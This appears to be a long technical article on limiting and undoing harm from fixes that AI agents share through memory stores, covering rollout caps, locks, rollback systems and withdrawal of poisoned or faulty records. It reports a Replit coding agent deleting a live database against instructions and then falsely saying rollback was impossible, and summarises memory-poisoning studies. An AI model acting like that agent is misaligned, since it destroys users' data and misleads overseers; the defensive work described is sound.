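A fix that misfits 10% of systems passes three trials in a row 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misfit, the operator needs 29 trials:

| Systems the fix misfits | Chance that three trials all succeed | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing a misfit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 59 |
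| 1% | 97% | 299 |

Successes in a shared store are usually even weaker evidence, because agents don't pick systems at random. Five confirmations from services as small as A are much like one trial repeated five times.

Copies make the support look even stronger. An agent that applies A's record may store its own account of the result, and other agents may do the same. A later search could then return five records with the same recommended limit of 200, although only A's agent worked out the diagnosis. In the exposure model above, five repetitions could raise the chance of adoption from 20% to 67% without adding any evidence.

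The store can use provenance to correct for this. It can group all records that derive from the same original, return them as one result, and show how many different kinds of system have tried the fix. Seeing "five confirmations, all on services with one or two instances" would give B's agent a reason to hesitate, which a score of 1.0 would not.

### Controls that limit the spread

Four controls follow from these failures. They rest mainly on experience with ordinary automation, because there is little evidence about agents that change production systems. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents in network and IT operations. It finds comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change configurations or act in a continuous loop. It proposes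 that each level of autonomy should have its own limits on execution, independent gates, and duties for rollout and rollback. This proposal is the paper's own synthesis and isn't presented as a tested design.

#### A cap on uses before confirmation

The store or the deployment program can limit how many systems use a fix before anyone knows how it turned out. Suppose 40 services have the failure that a record describes. The operator releases the fix to one service, then to three, nine and 27, and stops after any batch that contains a misfit. If the checks catch every misfit before the next batch begins, the average number of services harmed is:

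| Services the fix misfits | All 40 at once | In four batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The cap protects very well against a fix that is wrong almost everywhere, but it does little when a fix is wrong only in rare cases. The early batches are too small to reveal those cases, and most of the harm comes in the last batch, so preconditions have to screen those cases out.

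Batches also delay the fix. If each one needs seven days of checks, the last 27 services wait three weeks, which is too long for a service that is failing now. The cap should therefore block only unattended use of the fix. When a service reaches the cap, its agent can still propose the change and ask a person to approve it.

The limit has to apply before agents act. If 40 agents search the store in the same minute, they will all see a record with no reported failures, and a cap based on reported results would let them all proceed. Each agent should have to reserve one of a few slots before it applies the fix and release the slot when the checks finish. A company can build this into its deployment program, but a public store that only hands out text can't enforce it, because the store doesn't control what agents do after they read a record.

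#### Trials on unlike systems

Choosing trial systems deliberately can replace many random trials. If ten of a company's 100 services resemble B, three random trials will miss all ten about 73% of the time. An operator who starts with the service that has the most instances will find the misfit on the first trial.

The operator can use the preconditions to choose which systems to try the fix on. For the pool fix, the operator would pick the service with the most instances, the database with the lowest cap, and a database that several other programs share. These trials should run on test copies where possible, because they are meant to make the fix fail. The operator should also include a few randomly chosen services, because the fix may depend on a condition nobody thought of.

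#### One remediation at a time for each dependency

If two agents want to change things that rely on the same dependency, the second should wait until the first change has passed its early checks. A simple way to do this is to lock the dependency. Service A's agent takes the database lock before it changes the pools, and the database's agent has to wait. A lock on Service A alone would not help, because the two agents work on different systems and the database is all they share.

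Locks need an expiry time in case an agent crashes while holding one, but this means an agent might pause, lose its lock to another agent, and then resume and make its change anyway. The delayed Enactor at AWS failed in a similar way when it acted on an outdated check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a remedy called epoch fencing. Each lock has a number that goes up whenever the lock changes hands. The system receiving a change checks the number at the moment of the change and rejects any request with an old one. A request with a current number must still pass normal validation.

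The lock slows repairs when several are urgent, so a person should be able to override it. It also protects only the dependencies the operator has identified. Few people would think of AWS's ability to launch new servers as a dependency that two repairs share, although both Redshift and the load balancers' tests depended on it that night.

#### An automatic stop

Cloudflare detected its failure in three minutes, but distribution continued for three hours. The store should therefore stop releasing a fix as soon as any service reports a failure after using it, even if nobody yet knows whether the fix was responsible. If the fix turns out to be harmless, the main downside is a delay.

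Some limits should apply even when every report looks good, because reports arrive late. An operator might allow a fix to change no more than five services an hour, or no more than a tenth of the instances behind any one service. AWS is adding a similar limit, which it calls velocity control, on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

The stop also has to work while other systems are down. During Cloudflare's November outage, many customers could not log in to its dashboard because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had also failed. Security controls also kept some engineers from the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to get authorisation for 18 important internal services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill in April 2026. For a store of fixes, the safest arrangement is permission that expires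 automatically. If an agent can't reach the store or read the telemetry, it should not apply a shared fix without a person's approval.

An automatic stop should only prevent further use of the fix. The failover at AWS was a safety mechanism, but it removed working capacity when its measurements were wrong. A stop that also restarted services or removed instances could cause another failure. A stop that only prevents further use leaves the new limit in place on every service that has already changed.

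## Undoing a fix in production

After a store stops releasing a bad fix, someone still has to undo it on every service that has already applied it. Few systems have a built-in way to undo their agents' actions. A 2026 survey found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered, about 6%. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, writes that the software companies use to control access has a related gap, because it can allow or deny a request but cannot order the rollback of a change that has already taken effect.

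### Four classes of action

*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) sorts repair actions into four classes by how a system can recover if the action fails. In this design, an agent can choose from only seven actions, such as restarting a service or limiting its traffic, and a small trusted program carries them out. The last column of the table applies the four classes to agents that work without approval.

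| Class | Meaning | Example | Rule for automatic use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restartable | Repeating the action is safe | Restarting a crashed instance | The agent may retry, up to a limit |
| Reversible | Software can apply a known opposite | Adding two instances, then removing two | The agent may act if the opposite action is ready to run |
| Compensatable | Someone has to specify the steps that offset the action | Diverting traffic away from a service | The agent may act only if its plan already contains those steps |
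| Irreversible | Nothing undoes the action | Deleting a database table | The agent waits for a person's approval |

Bindschaedler classifies restoring an earlier configuration as compensatable. The pool fix is also a configuration change, so the agent should save the old limit of 50 before raising it to 200.

The class of an action doesn't show whether it is safe. As Bindschaedler points out, a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it. Even a restart can disrupt other services. In Alibaba's request records, restarting one service would affect a median of 8 services and a maximum of 177. Undoing an action can also become unsafe. If traffic has grown since an agent added two instances, removing them may overload the remaining ones.

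Bindschaedler compared agents restricted to the list with agents that had full command-line access. An action counted as harmful if it increased a service's errors or delays by more than 10% for over 30 seconds. On a small social network with planted faults, the unrestricted agents caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents. The restricted agents caused no harm in 30 incidents, or in another 50 where a second model reviewed their plans. With samples this small, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 12% without the review and 7% with it. The paper's headline figure, a 95% reduction in harm, comes from a simulation.

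These results support restricting agents to a short list of actions. They are weak evidence about rollback, because the restricted agents did no harm that needed undoing in the live tests.

### Rolling back before the next attempt

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use rollback to let an agent try several repairs. STRATUS is the research system that later took part in the SREGym tests. It divides an incident among four agents:

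1. **Detection.** This agent reads telemetry and reports a failure.
2. **Diagnosis.** This agent looks for the faulty component and the cause.
3. **Mitigation.** This agent plans a repair and runs the commands.
4. **Undo.** This agent reverses the commands if the repair fails.

A fixed program decides which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read, and the other two never make changes at the same time.

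The safety rule is called transactional no-regression. It uses a score for how badly the system is doing:

**severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines**

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinite severity. Before each repair, STRATUS records the system's state. The mitigation agent then runs up to 20 commands. Under the formal rule, STRATUS keeps the change if severity is no higher than before; otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. In practice, STRATUS also rolls back repairs that fail to end the problem, so each new attempt begins from the original state.

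In one of the team's examples, an agent stops a service to install a new version, and the new version is faulty. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent returns the system to its earlier state, with severity at 15. In another example, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and STRATUS keeps the change.

The proof is short. A repair that STRATUS keeps ends with severity no higher than when it started, and a repair that STRATUS undoes ends where it started. Severity between repairs therefore never exceeds its level when the incident began. This depends on three assumptions:

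- Only one agent changes the system at a time.
- An undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- Each repair has a limited number of commands.

The guarantee does not cover what happens during a repair. The intermediate states that Chen, Pan and colleagues call "hidden" are hidden only from the other agents, and customers still experience the rise to 30.

The score also measures only damage that is already visible, so STRATUS would keep the pool fix if Service B's agent applied it on a quiet evening. Deleting records that no program was reading might not change the score.

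#### How STRATUS restores the old state

Exact undo is the hardest of the three assumptions to meet. STRATUS keeps a stack of the commands it has run, along with the earlier state of whatever each one changed. Its undo agent reverses the commands one by one, starting with the newest. This suits Kubernetes, where engineers declare the state they want and the software brings the system into line with it, so the agent can undo a change by declaring the old state again.

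STRATUS blocks some commands it could not reverse, such as deleting an entire namespace (a named group of resources). It makes others recoverable, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent asks to delete it. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and for interactions with outside systems. They also warn that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

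#### How much the undo helped

The team tested STRATUS on two benchmarks with GPT-4o, then removed parts of it to see what each contributed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full STRATUS | 69.2 | 50.0 |
| Retries without undo | 23.1 | 50.0 |
| One attempt only | 15.4 | 11.1 |

The best earlier agents solved 46.2% of the AIOpsLab problems and 9.2% of the ITBench problems. STRATUS solved 1.5 times as many on AIOpsLab and 5.4 times as many on ITBench.

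Undo raised the number of problems solved on AIOpsLab from three to nine. Without it, each new attempt had to deal with the damage left by the last one. Undo made no difference on ITBench, because a failed attempt seldom left anything that blocked the next and restarts alone clear many of the benchmark's alerts, a weakness that Clark and colleagues later criticised.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model that more often repairs the system on its first attempt would benefit less from undo. Retrying also takes time. STRATUS averaged about 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under four minutes for the best earlier agent.

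### Undoing a chain of steps

STRATUS can restore a saved state because no other agent makes changes during a repair. A repair that lasts for hours, or involves several companies' systems, usually can't stop others from making changes. For such work, engineers often use a saga, a pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed for databases in 1987. A saga is a chain of steps that take effect immediately, each paired with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

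For example, an agent might move Service A to a larger database:

| Step | Compensating action |
| --- | --- |
| Create the new database and copy the data into it | Delete the new database |
| Connect Service A to the new database | Copy any new records back and reconnect A to the old database |
| Connect the billing program to the new database | Reconnect the billing program to the old database |

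If the agent can't connect the billing program, it has to reconnect Service A to the old database before it deletes the new one, or A will have no database. The compensating action also has to copy records back to the old database, because customers may have placed orders while A was using the new one.

Unlike a conventional database transaction, a saga does not hide unfinished work from other programs. Another agent could read one of those orders and act on it before the saga reverses the move.

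Bindschaedler also uses the saga pattern. The trusted program logs the start of a repair, each completed action and the outcome, so that it can finish or reverse the repair after a crash. If a compensating action fails, the program alerts a person instead of trying to compensate for that failure.

#### Building the chain from a log

Agents choose their steps as they go, so nobody can write the whole undo in advance. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, therefore build the undo from a record of what the agent did:

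1. **Log.** RAC intercepts every tool call and records its inputs and result.
2. **Recover.** If a call fails, RAC retries when the error looks temporary, then asks a model for another tool that could do the job.
3. **Compensate.** If neither works, RAC finds a compensating tool for each completed call and runs these tools in reverse order.
4. **Report.** RAC tells the agent what failed and what it has undone, and the agent decides how to continue.

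For instance, a tool that books a flight pairs with one that cancels the booking, and RAC passes the booking reference from the first to the second. Developers can declare these pairs in the agent's settings or in the tool's description. If they haven't, RAC uses a model to infer them.

When RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having changed nothing. Perera and colleagues chose this default because many harmless tools, such as a command that prints text, have no compensating tool, and an error each time would disrupt ordinary work. The default is too risky for production, where a tool that deletes a table may also lack a compensating tool. An operator should treat any tool without one as irreversible until someone has confirmed that it only reads.

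RAC can also stop partway through an undo. If a compensating action fails, RAC reports the error and leaves the remaining steps as they are, so a person has to finish the undo.

In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking was set up to fail, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a more capable model. Agents built on the same framework without RAC failed every run with both models.

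Perera and colleagues attribute the stronger model's poor results to hallucination. In this test, RAC relied on a model to identify the compensating tools, and they did not repeat it with handwritten pairs. Three runs are too few to show which model is better, but writing the pairs in advance would remove one source of error.

### Holding changes back

Another approach is to delay an agent's changes until software has checked them together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the agent's file changes to a private copy called shadow state. The agent can read the changed files, but other programs still read the originals. Messages and requests to outside services wait in an "outbox".

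At the end of the task, Cordon checks where each result came from, what the agent is allowed to do and what is waiting in the outbox. It then either moves the files into place and releases the messages, or discards everything. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and prepare to post the summary in a chat channel. Each step looks routine on its own, but Cordon can trace the summary back to the key before the message is sent.

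The team wrote 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect. Without Cordon, the agent produced that effect in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. The same team designed both Cordon and the workflows, so this result is weak evidence of how well Cordon handles risks the team didn't think of.

#### The 4.17-millisecond rollback

A separate test measured rollback in 15 trials of five scripted failures, with no model involved. It compared Cordon with three ways of restoring files with Git, the version-control program. Times are medians.

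| Method | Rollback alone | Whole recovery | Differences left (median) | Trials able to continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 179 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

A whole recovery includes the failed step, the rollback and a check that work can continue. Cordon took longer to complete one because it does more bookkeeping before anything fails, but it restored files more completely. Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git was not tracking, and even the version with a clean-up step failed when the agent had changed file permissions.

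Cordon takes 4.17 milliseconds to discard local changes that are still waiting for approval. That time does not include undoing anything in an outside service. Once Cordon has released a message or request, it can only record what it sent and support a compensating action.

Cordon would help only a little with the pool fix. It could hold back the edited configuration file while a program checked the precondition. But only live traffic can show whether a new limit works. Once Service B's instances have loaded that limit, discarding a private copy of the file no longer undoes the change.

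### Restoring the pool limit at Service B

At the morning peak, each of B's six instances has a limit of 200 connections. Together they hold all 500 connections that the database accepts, about 83 each, and the database is refusing more. The agent saved the old limit of 50, so it can easily restore it in the configuration file.

That alone may not free any connections. Many pools check the limit only when opening a new connection, so existing connections stay open until the pool retires them, which can take a long time under heavy traffic. Some programs also read the limit only when they start. The limit can therefore be set to 50 in the configuration while the database still has no free connections.

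A safer undo has six steps:

1. **Take the database lock.** An undo needs it as much as the original fix did.
2. **Check the current limit.** If it is no longer 200, someone has changed it since, and writing 50 would erase that change. The agent should stop and ask a person.
3. **Write the old limit everywhere.** The agent puts 50 in the configuration file, so that any instance that restarts will use it. If the pool allows it, the agent also lowers the limit on the running instances.
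4. **Drain and restart one instance.** The agent stops sending it new requests, waits for current ones to finish and then restarts it. The restart closes its 83 or so connections.
5. **Return its traffic.** The agent checks that the instance can reach the database, sends it requests again and moves to the next one.
6. **Check the total.** B should now hold no more than 300 connections, and the database should refuse none. The agent releases the lock and reports the fix as a failure, so that the store can deal with the record.

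If the agent can't lower the limit on running instances, they may take the connections that each restart frees. The figures from the staged rollout then apply in reverse, so the maximum number of connections B can open doesn't fall below the database's cap until the fifth restart. Until then, high enough demand could keep the database full, and a restarted instance might not get the connections it needs. The agent may have to limit B's incoming traffic during the restarts, which turns some customers away.

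An engineer could free connections faster by closing them at the database. That would interrupt requests, and the programs that sent them might retry them without knowing whether the first attempt had taken effect.

Even a perfect undo brings back the original timeouts. The incident should stay open until someone finds a remedy that suits B.

### What rollback leaves behind

Restoring a system's settings does not reverse effects outside the system. A refund returns a customer's money, but the customer has still seen the charge and may have missed another payment because of it. Researchers disagree about how to classify such actions. *UndoBench*, a set of recovery tests for agents, labels a cross-border wire transfer compensatable and an urgent page to an engineer irreversible, while Bindschaedler treats all payments and messages to users as irreversible. Treating them all as irreversible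 is the safer default for an agent that works without approval.

Other agents may also have made changes that depend on the fix. Suppose that after the fix, a cost-saving agent finds that one of Service A's two instances can handle all the traffic with 200 connections, and removes the other. Setting the limit back to 50 would then leave A with 50 connections in total, half as many as it had before the fix.

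*DART* (2026) addresses this problem in structured agent workflows, where a system may try to redo one failed step and keep the work completed after it. The paper concludes that saved checkpoints are necessary but not sufficient, because the system also needs a rule for deciding whether the later work will still be valid after the rollback. In the paper's tests, DART recovered correctly in cases where simpler local rollback failed, and it allowed no unsafe rollbacks.

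Operators could start with a simpler rule. Before undoing a fix, the agent lists every later change to the same service or its dependencies. If there are any, it passes the decision to a person.

#### What a backup recovers

When an agent deletes data, it may be impossible to restore unless someone kept a copy. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database, with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried Replit's rollback anyway and it worked.

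Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. The case shows why operators should not rely on the agent that caused the damage to tell them whether recovery is possible. They should have a written restore procedure and practise it before they need it.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete the backup too, so it should be in a separate account whose credentials the agent doesn't have. Even then, it restores the data only as of the time of the backup. If a company backs up its order database at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., the restored copy lacks 13 hours of orders. A separately stored log of changes can fill much of that gap, but the operator has to stop replaying it just before the deletion.

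Restoring the backup can't undo what happened outside the database in those 13 hours. Customers have received confirmations for orders that the company no longer has on record, and suppliers may already have shipped some of them.

#### Requests sent twice

Restoring old data can also make a program repeat its work. Suppose a program sent refunds at noon and marked them as paid in the same database. After the company restores the 2 a.m. backup, those refunds look unpaid, and the program may send them again.

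A lost reply can cause the same error even when nothing has been restored. In all 12 final test workflows in *UndoBench* (2026), the failure comes after a change takes effect but before the agent receives confirmation. An agent that assumes the request failed will send it again.

Some services guard against duplicate requests with an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiver recognise and ignore a repeated request. In UndoBench, the wire transfer has such a key, but the pager call and the bank ledger entry have no protection. For those, the agent should check whether the first request took effect before sending another.

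Cordon, a system by Chen, Dong and colleagues, stores a key with every action in its outbox. After a crash, it resends an action it had already sent only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Without that evidence, it records that the outcome is uncertain and leaves the action for an audit or a compensating step.

After a restore, a key prevents a duplicate refund only if the program produces the same key again. A key based on the order number would match the earlier refund, but a new random key would make the repeat look like a separate request. The receiving service must also still have the old key on record. The safest course is to keep a log of sent requests outside the database and compare it with the restored data before the refund program restarts.

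## Withdrawing a bad fix from shared memory

Restoring Service B ends the damage there but leaves the bad record in the store. B's original timeouts return, so its agent will search again and may retrieve the same advice and raise the limit to 200. An EvoMap agent searches its local store first, so it would still find a copy it saved last month even after the hub had removed the original. Agents may also have condensed the record into summaries or general skills, which have new identifiers and different wording.

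A full withdrawal has five steps:

1. **Block retrieval** of the record and every known copy.
2. **Trace** every system that used the record and every entry that agents derived from it.
3. **Check the systems** that agents changed.
4. **Correct or delete** the entries.
5. **Keep an audit copy** that no agent can retrieve.

Blocking comes first because tracing can take days, and agents could apply the fix in the meantime. Deletion has to wait until tracing is complete, because the entries may contain the links to their copies.

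### One record, two summaries and five services

Suppose the store accepted an early version of the pool record that had no precondition. A summarising agent turned it into a short timeout note with the advice to raise the limit to 200 whenever a pool is full. Months later, another agent wrote a database guide and took this advice from the note. Agents have now changed five services, and no other programs use the services' databases.

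| Service | Source of the change | Most connections it can open | Database accepts | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Its agent's own diagnosis, which became the record | 3 × 200 = 600 | 500 | Lower the limit to 166 or less |
| B | The record | 6 × 200 = 1,200 | 500 | Restore the limit of 50 |
| C | The timeout note | 2 × 200 = 400 | 500 | Keep the change |
| D | The database guide | 4 × 200 = 800 | 1,000 | Keep the change |
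| E | The database guide | 8 × 200 = 1,600 | 1,000 | Restore the limit of 50 before it fails |

The figures use the maximum number of instances each service can run, so Service A fails the check even though the two instances it normally runs are safe.

If the store logs only direct copies of a record, the trace finds the timeout note and services A, B and C. It misses the database guide and services D and E. D is safe, but E could overload its database at the next peak. The guide also stays in the store, where more agents can apply it or copy its advice into new entries.

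To prevent this, each derived entry should list all its ancestors. The guide would then list both the note and the record, so one search for the record's identifier would find it. Agents with local copies should check a list of withdrawn identifiers each time before applying a fix, and that check also needs the fix's full list of ancestors.

Checking the services the trace identifies shows which ones to change back. Undoing the fix everywhere would bring back the timeouts at C and D for no benefit.

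### Blocking a record in existing stores

In cq, a flag lowers a unit's confidence, but the format on the project's *Schema* page has no rule for removing a flagged unit from search results. Its relevance formula doesn't use confidence either, so a flagged unit is scored as just as relevant to a query as before. The person or agent that flags a unit can add an explanation, but the server never passes it on to agents that search. B's agent might see that someone had flagged the pool fix as incorrect, without learning that it fails on services with many instances.

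The format has a field that names a unit's replacement, which is useful for corrections, but no standard field that lists the units a unit was made from. An operator therefore can't use the format to trace a summary back to a bad unit. *cq exchange* lets people accept or reject proposed units but doesn't describe how to withdraw one they have accepted.

EvoMap gave authors even less control when Ye and colleagues studied it in early 2026. The researchers could not delete their own test Capsules from the hub, and an author who discovered a dangerous mistake in a published fix could not have deleted it either.

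Zep Agent Skills, described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to what blocking requires. It links each part of a skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system removes the dependent skills from search until someone repairs them. A store of fixes could do the same when an operator withdraws a record.

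### Tracing what came from the record

Yang and colleagues show in MemoryDojo how to trace a text through an agent's memory without a log of copies. They identify the original entries by comparing snapshots of the memory from before and after the session that stored the text. In each later session, a language model checks whether the agent has retrieved the text in exact, reworded or partial form. A matching entry that is not one of the originals must be a later copy.

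Depending on the memory system, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved the plain poisoned text retrieved at least one later copy. For text that an attacker had tuned, the range was 37% to 63%. The researchers did not test deletion, and they knew exactly which text to look for. Matching by content can also pick up an entry that another agent wrote independently, although an entry with the same bad advice needs checking anyway.

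A log made at the time would be more reliable. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; released early, in October 2026) proposes that the program coordinating a team of agents should record everything each task reads and writes, and link every write to the tasks that later used it. If a write proved bad, the program could undo only what depended on it, and unrelated tasks could continue. For the pool record, the log would show that whoever wrote the database guide had read the timeout note.

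Mraz and colleagues tested how often agents conflict when nobody tracks such dependencies, but they have not built the log or specified how much detail it should record. A log of everything an agent has read will link the bad fix to many unrelated entries, because agents don't rely on every entry they read.

LinEra, another system in the survey by Lin and colleagues, shows how much memory can be lost through those extra connections. It treats every source the writer could see as a dependency, and deleting a source makes everything derived from it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the writer summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. The agent's question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with the long summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with the short ones. A store should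 therefore summarise a few related fixes at a time, and use a broad log to decide what to block and check before anyone deletes anything.

Sometimes the operator sees harm but doesn't know which record caused it. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks an agent's memories by estimating whether each one caused the harmful behaviour and checking how poorly it fits with the rest. It used no labels showing which memories were poisoned, and removing the highest-ranked ones substantially reduced the success of attacks in two tests.

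#### What happens when only the source goes

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, measured the effect of removing bad entries but leaving later entries derived from them. An agent worked through command-line tasks in five rounds and wrote new skills after each one, while able to see its existing ones. Its success rate rose until the third round, then fell most of the way back. Removing the skills that had caused the decline recovered only 17% of the lost performance. The agent had reused their faulty reasoning in later skills without recording where it came from.

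Lin and colleagues also removed every descendant of the bad skills, using knowledge that an ordinary operator would not have. They report that this recovered more of the loss, but not all of it. *SkillJack* (2026) found similar persistence in an attack, where derived skills kept 80% of their harmful effect after the researchers deleted the source records.

Shang and colleagues call this contamination irreversible and conclude that a store has to catch bad skills before agents can use them. Checking a skill before promotion is certainly easier than withdrawing it later. But withdrawal is difficult partly because existing skill libraries don't record which skills an agent could see when it wrote a new one, and a store can easily start recording that. Removing all of a bad skill's descendants can also do harm, because a descendant may contain good advice as well as the inherited mistake.

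### Deleting or correcting the entry

A malicious record is the easiest case. If a fix sends database traffic to an attacker's server, the store should delete the record and reject any later submission that contains the same address. The pool record is harder to judge because the larger pool did end A's timeouts, and the harm came from the missing condition.

If the store deletes the pool record, the next agent with full pools and a lightly loaded database may well submit the same fix. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent was looking for a label on a page of ServiceNow, a program for managing IT requests. The agent had stored one wrong answer in three forms: a corrupted observation, a factual statement based on it, and a short answer. One repair method deleted all three memories, and the agent produced the same wrong answer again.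 Other methods also deleted the memories but left the agent with a different wrong answer. The agent recovered the right answer when the repair also reran the steps that had depended on the error. The paper's own method then replaced the bad memories with correct ones.

#### Good and bad advice in one entry

An entry that mixes good and bad advice is hard to correct. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes a rule that an agent learned from tasks with distracting text. Half of the rule came from the distraction and half was a real requirement of the task. The agent cited the rule on 75 of 80 test items and answered 56 of those correctly, so deleting it would have removed useful advice too. The paper argues for recording the source of each clause. In the timeout note, "check whether the pool is full" and "raise the limit to 200" would then have separate sources, and an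 editor could remove only the second clause.

Automatic repair often removes too much. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. After successful poisoning, the agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of cases. They kept the harmless memories they needed in only 62.5% of cases, and did both in 56.1%.

*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory, reports a recovery test with 30 poisoned entries. Its score penalises both failures:

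**recovery = harmonic mean of (poison removed, useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison returning**

Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero, because the first removes no poison and the second leaves nothing useful. A set of content filters scored only 0.036 as a recovery method. Provenance helped most in the test, but it failed when a harmful instruction was part of an otherwise genuine memory. No automatic method removed such an instruction without destroying the memory. memorywire therefore quarantines these entries for a person to review, which is also sensible for a fix record that mixes good and harmful content.

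*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories and reinforcing harmless ones. This could suit a doubtful entry, but a fix that has already caused an outage should disappear from search immediately.

#### Keeping a warning

A corrected pool record would replace the number 200 with the rule for calculating a safe limit. Unlike deleting the record, correcting it would also leave a warning about where the fix must not be used, with B's failure as evidence.

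Some indirect evidence supports keeping warnings. In Pan and colleagues' tests, agents resisted a biased selection of successes much better when they could see the whole pool of experiences. A-MemGuard, one of the defences in those tests, turns each attack it detects into a lesson for later use. But a warning can backfire. Agents tend to copy what they retrieve, and *MemSyco-Bench* found that they can be swayed even by a memory they know to be outdated. A warning that describes the jump from 50 to 200 in detail might encourage an agent to repeat it.

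No study appears to have directly compared deleting a bad fix with keeping a warning about it. Until one does, the safer design is to put the warning in a precondition that code checks. B's agent would then receive "not applicable: 1,200 connections requested, 500 accepted" and no old instructions to imitate. If a condition is too complicated to check in code, the store can keep the warning for human readers and withhold the fix from automatic use.

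### An audit copy that agents cannot retrieve

Investigators still need the original text of a bad fix, for example to recognise a reworded copy or explain an outage. *VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) gives a clear rule for keeping it. The system it describes uses agents to look for signals that might predict share returns, and sometimes tries to skip several rounds of work. It makes each attempt in a separate workspace. If the result fails any of four checks, the system deletes the workspace and continues from the last accepted state. It keeps an audit record marked as rolled back, but excludes that record from the active pool of signals, the agents' memory and the examples of success used for training.

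Li and colleagues present this separation as a property of the design and did not stress-test it. The problem is also easier in VST than in a shared store, because VST's workspace stays separate until the checks pass, while many agents may already have read a fix published to a shared store. VST's audit log only allows additions, but it has no way to detect tampering with earlier records.

The audit copy of a withdrawn fix belongs in a separate database that agents have no credentials for. If the copy stayed in the main store with a "withdrawn" label, any search that ignored the label would return it. When a record contains passwords or customer data that the company has to erase, the operator can keep the identifiers and links without the content.

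Restoring a backup can undo a withdrawal. If the main store crashes and the operator restores last month's copy, the pool record and both summaries return. Lin and colleagues propose that restoring a memory should preserve deletions made since the backup. The operator therefore needs to keep the list of withdrawals outside the store and reapply it before agents reconnect.

Finally, the operator should test the withdrawal by searching the store with the failure reports from all five services, worded many different ways. If 300 varied searches return none of the bad entries, the true share of similar searches that would return one is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. This test covers only ordinary search, so the operator should also check the database directly, along with the agents' local stores and any plans that agents have prepared but not yet carried out.
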